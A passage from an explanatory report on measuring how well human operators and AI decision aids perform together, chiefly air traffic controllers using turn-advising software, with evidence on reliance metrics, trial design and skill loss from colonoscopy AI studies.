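To find out whether a design works, an organization has to test it with the people who will use it and count how many of their decisions are right. This applies even to designs that seem sensible, such as showing a fall-back beside a surprising advisory. Explanations also seemed sensible, but in several experiments they led people to accept more wrong advice.

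### Three scores from the same cases

The test has to measure how well operators decide alone, how well the AI decides alone and how well they decide together. All three scores should come from the same cases, since otherwise a difference might only mean that one set of cases was easier. For the software that proposes turns, a trial could go like this:

1. Collect recorded conflicts that the developers have never used to build or adjust the software. Keep the data as the software would have received it, including any old speed reports.
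2. Decide in advance what counts as a right decision, such as one that keeps all aircraft at least five miles apart even if the pilot responds 30 seconds late.
3. Run the software on every case and score its advisories.
4. Have licensed controllers record their own choice in each case, then show them the advisory and let them keep or change that choice.
5. Score the first choices and the final ones by playing them out in a simulator.

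Test participants should be qualified for the job. Most of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, and seven used a simulated AI, so their results are a poor guide to how licensed staff would use a real system.

The workload should also be realistic. A controller who has only one conflict to resolve will examine advisories that she might accept unread if she were also handling fourteen other aircraft. The trial therefore needs background traffic, radio calls and real time limits, and some runs should be as busy as the sector ever gets.

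Suppose a trial covers 400 conflicts, each with one right and one wrong answer. As before, the controllers are right 85% of the time and the AI is right 90% of the time.

| First choices | Cases | After seeing the advisory | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 306 | Controllers kept the shared answer | 306 |
| Only the AI right | 54 | Controllers followed the AI in 43 | 43 |
| Only the controller right | 34 | Controllers kept their own answer in 17 | 17 |
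| Both wrong | 6 | Controllers kept the shared answer | 0 |

Together, the controllers and the AI were right in 366 cases (91.5%), more than the controllers alone (340) or the AI alone (360).

### What acceptance, trust and satisfaction leave out

The controllers' final decisions matched the advisory in 372 of the 400 cases, an acceptance rate of 93%. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) show in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that an acceptance rate is a poor measure of accuracy, so this figure alone doesn't show that the system works. If the AI is right 90% of the time and its advice is accepted 93% of the time, final accuracy can be anywhere from 83% to 97%.

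The range depends on which 28 advisories the controllers overrode. If they had overridden only wrong advisories, they would have added 28 right decisions to the AI's 360 and scored 97%. If they had overridden only right ones, they would have lost 28 right decisions and scored 83%. Overriding 28 advisories at random would have given about 84%, slightly worse than the controllers did without help.

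An acceptance rate can rule out complementarity, though. An operator who accepts fewer than 80% of this AI's advisories cannot beat it. Even if she corrects all of its errors, she also overrides too many correct advisories.

Final accuracy on its own can mislead too. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine two kinds of explanation for an AI that is right 70% of the time. Both raise people's accuracy from 50% to 60%. With the first, people accept less of the AI's advice but choose as well as possible which advice to accept. With the second, they accept almost all of it, and they are wrong every time they override it. The designer should keep working on the first kind, because the second only makes people more compliant.

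Trust ratings measure an operator's attitude to the system as a whole, not what she does in a particular case. She may follow a system she distrusts because she has no time to do anything else. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who gave higher ratings for trust and willingness to rely on the AI followed its recommendations more often (r = 0.425). But the ratings accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often people agreed with the AI, and the rate of agreement does not measure how often they were right.

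People who used the underlying evidence more tended to give lower trust ratings. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A low trust rating can therefore accompany the checking that an organization wants.

Operators' satisfaction can also be misleading. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment on cognitive forcing, participants liked the most effective designs least. Asking operators what they dislike is still useful, because they may identify a cluttered screen or a badly timed alert, but their answers cannot replace a count of correct decisions.

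### Two measures of reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose two measures that are closer to what a designer needs to know. Both use only cases in which the operator and the AI initially disagree and one of them is right.

**Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which the operator switches to the AI's answer, out of those where her first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. In the trial, there were 54 such cases and the controllers switched in 43, so the score is 80%.

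**Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which an operator who was right at first keeps her answer after receiving wrong advice. The controllers were right and the AI was wrong in 34 cases. The controllers kept their answer in 17 of them, so their score is 50%.

Someone who accepts every advisory scores 100% on the first measure and zero on the second, while someone who never changes her mind scores the reverse. The controllers in this trial readily take good advice, but they give up half of their right judgments when the AI contradicts them. Of the 34 final decisions that were wrong, 17 were wrong only because of the AI's advice. A designer who saw these scores would work more on helping controllers recognize bad advisories, perhaps by showing the age of the data, than on persuading them to accept good ones.

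Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases in which the operator and the AI first agree, because an unchanged answer doesn't show whether she relied on the AI or on herself. That makes sense for studying reliance, but it removes the six cases in which both were wrong, all of which are among the 34 final errors. A trial report should list these cases separately, because the controllers could score 100% on both measures without correcting any of them.

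In the experiment that introduced the measures, 200 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, before and after seeing an AI's answer. For some participants, the display also highlighted the words that had influenced the AI. Highlighting raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, a difference of borderline statistical significance, and left relative self-reliance almost unchanged (72% without it, 69% with it). Average trust ratings were nearly the same in both groups (4.5 and 4.4 out of 7), so a trust questionnaire would not have detected the change in behavior.

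The two scores can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations based on features alone, but to lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. A combined score can hide such differences. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, written reasons raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points, although participants became no better at rejecting wrong advice.

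### Whether the gain is real

Over 400 cases, the controllers and the AI together made six more correct decisions than the AI alone. The controllers gained 17 correct decisions by rejecting wrong advice and lost 11 by rejecting right advice. In the other 372 cases the final decision was the same as the AI's, so they didn't affect the difference.

If overrides were as likely to hurt as to help, at least 17 of the 28 would still help about 17% of the time, and a gap of six or more in either direction would appear about 34% of the time. The pair's true advantage over the AI could plausibly be anywhere from −1.1 to +4.1 percentage points. The controllers did exceed the break-even rate for beating the AI, but the trial is too small to show that they would do so again.

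The evidence that the controllers do better with the advice than without it is much stronger. Advice turned 43 wrong decisions into right ones and 17 right decisions into wrong ones. If the advice were equally likely to help or hurt, a gap that large would appear only about once in 1,000 trials. The organization could therefore say with some confidence that the advice helps its controllers, but not that controllers with the advice do better than the AI alone.

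A trial with a similar share of overrides would need about 2,400 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of 1.5 points over the AI. If each half-hour simulator run contains eight conflicts, the trial would take 300 runs, or 150 hours.

Even this figure holds only if the cases are independent, and decisions by the same person usually are not. Suppose 20 controllers handle 20 conflicts each. If results from the same controller have a correlation of only 0.05, the 400 cases provide about as much information as 205 independent ones. Recruiting more controllers is therefore better than giving each of them more cases.

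### One trial, several rates

A manufacturer could report overreliance in this trial's 400 cases as 57.5%, 50% or 19.3% without misreporting a single decision, depending on which of three approaches it used. Raees and Papangelis's review found that researchers had not settled on one set of measures. Ten of the 22 studies judged final decisions only by whether people accepted wrong advice or rejected right advice. Another ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. The review itself lists formulas for overreliance and underreliance that divide by all cases of initial disagreement.

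| Cases counted | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong advisories, or all right ones | 23 of 40 (57.5%) | 11 of 360 (3.1%) |
| Only those where following the AI would change the outcome | 17 of 34 (50%) | 11 of 54 (20.4%) |
| All initial disagreements | 17 of 88 (19.3%) | 11 of 88 (12.5%) |

Underreliance looks negligible at 3.1% because the calculation includes 306 cases in which the controller already agreed with the AI's correct advice and had no reason to reject it. The 57.5% for overreliance includes the six shared errors, which the other two rows leave out. A buyer comparing two systems should therefore ask for the counts behind each percentage.

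The remaining two studies examine whether the technology dominates its user, for better or worse. By that standard, the advice improved 43 decisions and made 17 worse. Some studies also report accuracy in cases where the operator and the AI initially disagreed, which is 60 of 88 here, or 68%. This figure is a useful summary, but it does not show whether the errors come from relying on the AI too much or too little.

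These rates can be calculated only when there is a right answer and the operator either accepts or rejects the advice, but a controller often adjusts an advisory instead. For numerical decisions, researchers sometimes calculate the weight of advice, which is the fraction of the way the operator moved from her first answer to the AI's. If she planned a turn of five degrees, the software advised ten and she chose eight, the weight is 0.6. Like an acceptance rate, this measures how much the advice influenced the operator, not whether it helped, so the trial must also compare the separation and extra distance that each turn would have produced.

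### What recording a first judgment changes

To calculate the two reliance measures, researchers need to know what the operator thought before seeing the advice. Twenty of the 22 studies asked for that first judgment. Asking for it changes how people use the advice. The veterinary radiologists, for example, agreed with the AI less often when they had first recorded their own diagnosis.

Schoeffer and colleagues raise two objections to having people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. People may anchor on their first answer, and in many real jobs nobody makes an independent decision first. If controllers will see advisories immediately in service, a trial that makes them decide first will probably overstate how often they keep a correct judgment when the AI is wrong.

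The alternative is to divide the cases into two sets, A and B, and the controllers into two groups. The first group solves set A without advice and set B with it, while the second group does the reverse. Every controller works with and without advice, and every case is solved both ways, but nobody sees a case twice or has to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. This gives a fair comparison of overall accuracy, but it can't show whether the advice changed a particular controller's mind.

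The operator's own answer to the same case from weeks earlier is also an unreliable guide to what she would have chosen today. In the MUFASA experiment, controllers rejected almost a quarter of the advisories that replayed their own solutions. Schoeffer and colleagues describe a statistical model that estimates how people rely on advice without asking them for a first judgment, but its developers tested it on sorting everyday photographs.

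A sensible compromise is to take the main result from the divided groups, with advisories appearing exactly as they will in service. In a smaller set of runs, testers can ask controllers for their judgment before showing them the advice, to find out why it helps or hurts. This problem does not arise if the finished system will require controllers to decide first.

### Errors too rare to appear in a trial

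The AI made 40 errors in the 400 cases, which gave the controllers plenty of chances to catch one. A system fit for air traffic control should make far fewer. If it is wrong once in 1,000 cases, there is a 61% chance that it will make no errors in a trial of 500. The controllers would then see only good advice, so the trial would not show how they treat bad advice.

If the AI makes no errors in n independent test cases, testers can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n. An AI with error rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of making no errors in n such cases, and this chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

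For 500 cases the limit is 0.6%, or one in 167, which is six times the rate the organization hoped to confirm. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take 3,000 error-free cases, because a system that fails exactly that often would get through 3,000 cases without an error only 5% of the time. The rule also assumes that the test cases are a fair sample of those in service, so a trial held in calm weather sets no limit on errors near thunderstorms.

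The AI's error rate is easier to measure than how often controllers catch its errors, because researchers can test the AI on thousands of recorded conflicts without a controller present. To estimate the share of errors that controllers catch to within ten percentage points, a trial needs about 100 wrong advisories. If the AI errs once in 1,000 cases, that many would take about 100,000 cases to arise naturally, so researchers have to plant them, in a simulator and never in live traffic.

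Planted errors give testers enough mistakes to observe, but they probably make operators more watchful than they would be in service. A controller who has seen three bad advisories in a morning will check the fourth carefully. In an extreme case, Schemmer and colleagues used an AI that was 86% accurate, but chose reviews on which it was wrong half the time so that they could observe enough errors. The participants' success in resisting wrong advice may be a poor guide to how they would treat the same AI at its normal accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment by Dunning and colleagues (2024), in which people quickly came to overrely on highly reliable automation but underrelied on less reliable automation.

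Suppose controllers in a trial catch 60% of planted errors when one advisory in 20 is wrong. In service, where one in 1,000 is wrong, the same catch rate would let 40 errors through in every 100,000 advisories. If they caught only 30% because errors were rarer, 70 would get through. The trial cannot show which figure is closer to the truth, so the safety case should treat the 60% catch rate as optimistic.

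Researchers can reduce the distortion by giving each controller a long run of correct advice and then a single wrong advisory, although this takes many controllers. If 12 of 20 catch the error, the estimate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 81%. Researchers can also plant errors at different rates in different groups and see whether the catch rate falls as errors become rarer. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, 2025) suggests simulations that last months instead of days or weeks, which would give people time to form the habits they will have in service.

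The planted errors should also resemble the system's real ones. Controllers can easily reject an advisory that turns one aircraft straight at another. Researchers should instead give the software an aircraft speed that is three minutes old, so that it produces a plausible mistake. Suspicious controllers will also reject more good advice, so the researchers should use separate sessions with no planted errors to measure how often they wrongly override the software.

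### AI agents take the trainee controllers' test

The most realistic published test of AI in air traffic control comes from Project Bluebird, a partnership between the UK air traffic company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, January 2026) assessed two AI systems under the framework NATS uses for its trainees. The tests took place in January and August 2025.

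New controllers at NATS take a five-month basic course that includes about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. UK regulations set what the course must cover. The researchers recreated the exercises in their own simulator and held 15 workshops with controllers and instructors to decide which parts of the course a machine could take. Developers could practice on the training exercises but not on the three used for the final assessment.

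In the assessment, each AI system controlled the sector by itself for three runs of 30 minutes. An instructor watched each run, graded the system's safety, controlling, planning and coordination on a four-point scale, and gave written reasons. A separate certified assessor then considered all the reports and judged each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A trainee needs a satisfactory grade in every competency to pass.

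One system, Hawk, follows rules drawn from interviews with experts. The other, Falcon, searches for efficient flight paths that satisfy the safety requirements.

| System and test date | Met the standard in | Fell short in |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

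Hawk improved after its developers revised it using the written comments, for example by making it detect conflicts earlier. The paper describes only three assessment exercises, so the August test probably reused them, and some of the improvement may be specific to those exercises.

The safety grades show why a trial needs expert judgment. Falcon never let two aircraft come closer than the required separation, so a count of violations would have given it a perfect score. But the instructors expect a controller to ensure separation, which means giving instructions that stay safe if the wind changes, the pilot is slow or no further instruction follows. By that standard, Falcon left aircraft unprotected in several situations. Hawk also kept the aircraft apart, but the assessor noted one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation. The ten-degree right turn in the crossing example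 has the same weakness, because it is legal only if it begins promptly.

Expert grades also have limits. The researchers asked at least seven instructors to grade each of 19 recorded runs, some by trainees and some by AI systems. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, well above chance but too low for a trial to depend on one person's grade. Instructors graded AI systems about as consistently as they graded trainees. They may also mark down a sound solution because it looks unfamiliar. Hawk scored higher than Falcon on controlling partly because its methods resembled those taught on the course.

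The "human in the loop" in the paper's title is the instructor who grades the run. No controller received advice from Hawk or Falcon or could override them, so the tests scored only the AI working alone, and a trial needs two other scores as well. The researchers also left out two of the course's six competencies, communication and human factors. The AI systems gave instructions through software rather than by radio, and the agreements with neighboring sectors were fixed in advance. The results therefore cannot show whether a controller would notice Hawk's unsafe instruction if it appeared as an advisory, or have time to correct it.

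A third Bluebird system, Mallard, addresses the weakness in safety by simulating each plan before acting on it. The simulations include changed winds, slow pilot responses and 15 minutes of lost radio contact. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026) report walkthroughs with controllers and early tests in simplified scenarios in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*. A full evaluation is still to come.

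### A checklist for the trial

Kirwan, who works at EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organization, drew up 165 requirements for AI systems that work with pilots and controllers. They are written as questions in eight areas, from the design process to the organization's readiness, and 51 of them overlap with EASA's guidance. Several cover difficult conditions that demonstrations tend to leave out. The left column below paraphrases some of these questions, and the right column describes how a trial of the turn-advising software could answer them.

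| Question | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Does the advice arrive in time for the operator to weigh it? | Measure how long the controller has between the advisory and the last moment when a small turn still works |
| Does the workload let her stay ahead of events? | Report both reliance measures separately for normal and peak traffic |
| Are there enough skilled people to recover if the AI fails? | Switch off the advisories without warning during a busy run |
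| Can the AI cope with unusual cases and biased data? | Run it alone on thousands of cases with old speeds, missing weather and rare aircraft types |
| Do operators know how the AI fails, and have they seen wrong advice in training? | Plant errors of each known kind and compare controllers who have had the training with those who have not |
| Can she check the true situation on displays that the AI has not filtered? | Plant an old speed and time how long she takes to find the current one |
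| Do the logs allow investigators to reconstruct a failure? | Give investigators only the logs from a run with a planted error and ask them what happened |

Project teams from HAIKU, a European research program, applied the requirements to three prototypes. One helps a startled pilot recover, another suggests diversion airports, and the third is the runway assistant for Alicante. A review typically took a full day with the design team. The review of the startle assistant raised 27 issues for further design work or testing, including whether the assistant might interfere with other alerts in an emergency.

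These reviews record what designers believe about their system, which may differ from what operators can do with it. One question is whether the AI can detect human errors and either notify the person or correct them. The answer was yes for all three prototypes, but the justification for the runway assistant was that it "has the potential to correct errors of judgment". A trial could test this by having controllers start from a flawed landing sequence and counting how often the assistant flags it. The trial should also record what happens when the controller does nothing, because the assistant then carries out its own proposal.

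## Keeping operators able to decide once the system is in use

The controllers in a trial learned to solve conflicts without the software. After three years with it, they will have accepted thousands of advisories, nearly all sound, and some newer colleagues will never have worked without it. A trial shows how well operators judge advice at the start. Relying on good advice can then erode that ability, so the organization has to keep measuring it and find ways to maintain it.

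### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper only five pages long, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge considered industrial plants where computers ran the process and operators watched, ready to take over. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. They leave the operator the rest, including checking the automation and taking over when it fails.
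2. To take over, the operator needs practiced skills, knowledge of how the process behaves and an up-to-date picture of what it is doing.
3. People acquire these things, and keep them, by controlling the process themselves.
4. Automation takes that work away.
5. The operator is therefore poorly prepared when the automation fails, which is when the process is behaving unusually and needs more skill than normal.

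More reliable automation makes the problem worse, because the operator gets even less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training. She also noted that the first generation of operators could hide the problem, because they still drew on skills they had learned running the plants by hand. Later operators would not have those skills.

Step 4 applies only partly to an advisory system, since the controller still makes every decision and speaks to the pilots. But Bainbridge thought advice had a similar effect, because someone following it gets no practice in working out the actions and reacts more slowly than someone who works them out herself. A controller still solves every conflict if she decides before she sees the advisory, but she may solve hardly any if it appears at once.

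Step 3 is the weak point in the argument because it doesn't include evidence of how much practice is enough to maintain a controller's skill. If an hour a week were enough, the irony would be easy to manage.

### Awareness, attention and skill

Suppose the software again uses an old speed report and advises the northbound aircraft to turn ten degrees right. Three controllers accept the advisory. The first had stopped following that aircraft and did not know that its pilot had slowed down. The second knew this but had stopped checking the displayed speed because it had been right for months. The third saw that the speed was old but could no longer judge that a right turn at the lower speed would leave hardly any room. The log records the same mistake for all three, although they made it for different reasons.

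Operators can lose awareness of the current situation within minutes, and rebuilding it takes time. Bainbridge reported that operators of manually controlled plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested this loss by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules to reach a recommendation, and varying how much control people kept. After the expert system failed, people with poorer awareness took longer to decide. Awareness depended largely on how much control people had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought people most likely lost awareness because they went from actively working on the problem to passively receiving answers.

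Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, found a similar pattern in a simulated control task, where people recovered worse from a failure if the automation had been carrying out the actions for them. These were laboratory tasks, however, and Jamieson and Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, doubt that such results predict what operators do in complex real work. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they reported that the expected pattern did not appear among plant operators in a realistic simulator. Licensed crews can fall back on procedures, colleagues and years of experience, which laboratory participants lack.

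An operator who understands the traffic well may still not check the advice for rare errors. Bainbridge cited studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch for rare events effectively for more than about half an hour. Making them write down readings did not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

Skill presumably takes longest to lose and longest to restore. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they used. The pilots' ability to handle the aircraft was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practiced it. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognizing a failed instrument. An air traffic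 controller might likewise keep giving clear instructions long after getting worse at choosing them.

### What happened to unaided colonoscopy

The most discussed evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a physician uses a camera to look through the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced such software in late 2021. From then on, the date determined whether the software was on or off. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centers introduced it and the three months after.

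The physicians found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 physicians had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

The study had no comparison group without the AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on 1 January 2022. The centers used the free capacity to take patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the physicians may have been more rushed, but the researchers had no data on how long each physician spent looking. The fall was about as large after they adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the reason for the examination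 was unknown for more than a third of patients. Rates also fell most at the two centers where they had been highest, which would happen if those high rates had been partly luck.

Detection with the AI switched on was 25.3%, lower than at the same centers before they had any AI. Earlier randomized trials found that such software raises detection by about eight points on average. The low figure could mean the physicians were contributing less even with the AI's help, but a change in the patients would explain it at least as well.

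Even if the AI caused the fall, three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that physicians became less motivated and less focused when they had to work without it. That would be a loss of effort, which can happen quickly. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), a series of randomized experiments with 1,222 people, participants used AI for about ten minutes on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. When they lost access to it, they performed worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. Ten minutes is too short a time to forget arithmetic, so they were probably making less effort.

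Later colonoscopy studies have not found the same decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian physicians through 5,013 examinations performed before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of five millimeters or more.

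| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced physicians | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced physicians | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's unaided detection had changed significantly. But the estimate is uncertain enough that the experienced physicians' true rate could have fallen to about 23%. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish physicians were still using AI on other days, while those in their own study had stopped, so the effect may disappear once physicians stop using AI.

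A Japanese hospital provides a test of that explanation because it installed AI in half of its examination rooms, so physicians worked both with and without it during the same three years. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) found no decline in unaided detection across 4,712 matched patients. However, the physicians' ordinary learning over those three years could have hidden a loss of skill.

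Budzyń and colleagues also suggested that AI may have looked good in earlier trials partly because it had made the unaided comparison group worse. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron, McKee and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing US veterans' hospitals that had the software with others that did not have it yet. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% where the software was available and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% where it was not. The software therefore improved detection, but the study did not settle whether physicians who had used it became worse without it.

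One study found a decline that other events might explain, and two found no decline but could have missed a moderate one. There is even less evidence from other specialties. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on lost skill only in the Polish study. The colonoscopy findings alone don't show whether radiologists or controllers are safe or at risk.

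### Operators who never worked without the AI

The physicians in these studies had all performed at least 100 colonoscopies before they used AI, but future trainees may use it from their first day. *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (ifeng, 2026) reports that Simar Bajaj, a medical student and journalist, and the surgeon Joseph Sakran argued in *The Guardian* that this early use is the greater danger. They wrote that a doctor who has forgotten how to reason may be able to relearn it, while one who never learned may not. Trainees used to struggle to list the possible diagnoses and then learn from what they had left out, but now they can ask a chatbot for a nearly complete list.

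A field experiment in schools suggests that an AI's design affects how well people perform later without it. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes how Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 high-school students either ordinary math practice, a chatbot that could supply answers, or an AI tutor that made them work on the problem. Practice scores rose by 48% with the chatbot and 127% with the tutor. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the chatbot scored 17% worse than those who had practiced without AI, while those who had used the tutor did no worse. An instructor who looked only at a trainee controller's results with the software could likewise overestimate how well the trainee would perform without it.

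*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that physicians who trained with AI performed better afterwards on some quality measures, but the study covered only six physicians.

People may also worry about losing a skill that no longer matters. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and health executive, recalled that he once worried that younger surgeons, trained in keyhole and robotic methods, did not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he said, surgeons could handle many of those complications without opening it.

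His example suggests a way to decide which skills to protect. A controller can safely lose a skill if another reliable method will be available whenever she needs it. For example, she may not need to calculate a closest point of approach in her head if a separate tool displays it. But she still needs to be able to judge whether a turn makes sense, because no other safeguard catches a plausible advisory based on bad data.

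### Countermeasures and what they cost

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Scientific American in 2026 that there was no established solution to the loss of skill. But several measures are plausible, and some have a little supporting evidence.

The simplest way to keep operators able to decide is to have them work regularly without the AI. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift, and Bajaj and Sakran want trainees to handle some cases alone, much as the FAA encourages airline pilots to fly by hand. The colonoscopy studies give this idea mixed support. The Polish physicians did 47% of their examinations without AI after its introduction, but their detection still fell. The Japanese physicians also worked without it about half the time, and their detection did not fall.

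Operators also lose the benefit of the advice when they work unaided. In the veterans' study, the change in detection was about five percentage points better where the software was available. If hospitals like those switched it off one day in ten, about five more of every 1,000 patients would go home with an undetected adenoma. A control center can limit the harm by choosing quiet periods, but then controllers practice on much easier traffic than they would face if the software failed at the morning peak. The software could also keep running out of sight and show the controller afterwards where it would have acted differently, giving her some feedback on her unaided choices.

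Simulators let operators practice handling heavy traffic and wrong advice without endangering anyone. *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) describes an experiment in which 24 people learned to run a simulated process with software that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the software fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but they were still at risk of following a wrong one. The experiment did not establish whether the habit lasts for months, so employers should probably repeat the training.

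If 50 controllers each spend four hours in the simulator every three months, they are away from live traffic for a total of 800 hours a year, about half of one full-time job, and the center also has to pay instructors. Bainbridge warned that instructors cannot simulate faults that nobody has thought of. Exercises should therefore teach general habits, such as checking the age of the data, as well as the response to each known error. She also advised against making the working system fail on purpose to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

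Giving operators an active part in the task may help them stay aware and attentive. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (Hancock, 2014), twelve professional pilots tracked a target, monitored instruments and fired weapons in a simulator. They responded faster to the monitoring task when the computer handled only part of the weapons task than when it handled all of it. Brandt and colleagues found that people using the NASA diversion tool felt more confident in their choices when they could adjust the weights behind its rankings and use its other teaming features. More confident choices are not necessarily more accurate, but adjusting the weights at least requires operators to think about what matters in the case.

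Active tasks take time, which can cancel out the benefit of the advice. Bainbridge described a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer too. The task should also be a necessary part of the decision, such as setting the separation margin. A controller who has to type "checked" before each acceptance will soon do it without looking.

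The other main option is to limit workload. *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection*, a 2026 conference poster from Montreal, covered 1,700 examinations. With AI, physicians found adenomas in 49.9% of patients in their first three examinations of the day and 39.9% in later ones. Without AI, the rate stayed at about 40% all day. Repeated alerts may have tired the physicians, though the patients they saw later in the day may also have differed. If alerts were the cause, a hospital could restore the benefit by giving each physician fewer AI-assisted examinations in a row, but it would have to employ more physicians or see fewer patients.

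Staffing also determines what happens when the software is unavailable. Suppose a controller can handle 15 aircraft with advice and 12 without. Four controllers can then manage 60 aircraft, but if the software fails, the same traffic needs five. An organization that has cut its staff to four has to keep a fifth controller available or be able to reduce traffic before the four are overwhelmed. It still needs this backup with systems such as CODA, which take over routine tasks as a controller's workload rises, because those tasks return to the controller if the system fails.

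### What a falling override rate means

To know whether these measures work, the organization needs a record of each advisory. The record should include the advice, the software version, the age of the data, the time left and the number of aircraft the controller was handling. It should also include her first judgment, if the system asks for one, her final action and the outcome. The outcome alone is not enough to judge her decision, because she may accept a bad turn and correct it a minute later, or the aircraft may pass safely by luck.

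Managers will probably look first at the override rate, because it is easy to calculate. Suppose controllers receive 1,000 advisories a month, of which 100 are wrong. They override 60 of the wrong ones and 45 of the right ones, an override rate of 10.5%. A year later, the rate has fallen to 6.1%. The table shows two ways this could have happened.

| | At first | A year later: better advice | A year later: less checking |
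|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advisories | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong advisories overridden | 60 | 12 | 35 |
| Right advisories overridden | 45 | 49 | 26 |
| Override rate | 10.5% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| Wrong advisories accepted | 40 | 8 | 65 |

If the advice has improved and the controllers check it as carefully as before, they now accept 8 wrong advisories a month instead of 40. If the advice is the same and they check it less, they accept 65.

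Reviewing only the overrides would make things worse. At first, 57% of them corrected a wrong advisory. When controllers check less, the figure stays at 57%, so a reviewer would see no change. When the advice improves, it drops to 20% because there are fewer errors to correct, and a manager might conclude that the controllers had become stubborn.

The organization therefore has to review a sample of the advisories that controllers accepted. They accepted 939 in both cases, but 65 of these were wrong when controllers were checking less and 8 when the advice had improved. Reviewers who examine 100 chosen at random will find three or more errors about 97% of the time if controllers are checking less, but only about 5% of the time if the advice has improved. Reviewers should see the original traffic and choose their own solution before they see the advisory. Otherwise, they may accept the same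 errors. At ten minutes each, 100 reviews take about 17 hours a month.

Very rare errors will usually be missing from a random sample, as they are from a trial, so reviewers can add cases where errors are more likely, such as those with old speed data or those where a second program disagrees with the first. They should keep these cases separate, because only the random sample gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate.

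The log can also include direct measurements. When there is plenty of time, the system could occasionally prompt controllers to enter their own solution before it shows the advisory, so that the organization can calculate the same reliance measures as in the trial. Every six months or so, controllers could solve recorded conflicts in the simulator without advice. Their scores are much more informative if the organization took the same measurement before it introduced the software, and if some comparable sectors still work without it. The Polish study had no such comparison group, so its result is hard to interpret.

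Controllers have to trust that the records will not be used against them. If a supervisor questions everyone who overrides more than average, controllers will accept more advisories to avoid the conversation. This is a third possible reason for a falling override rate in the log.

### Why a more accurate update can make decisions worse

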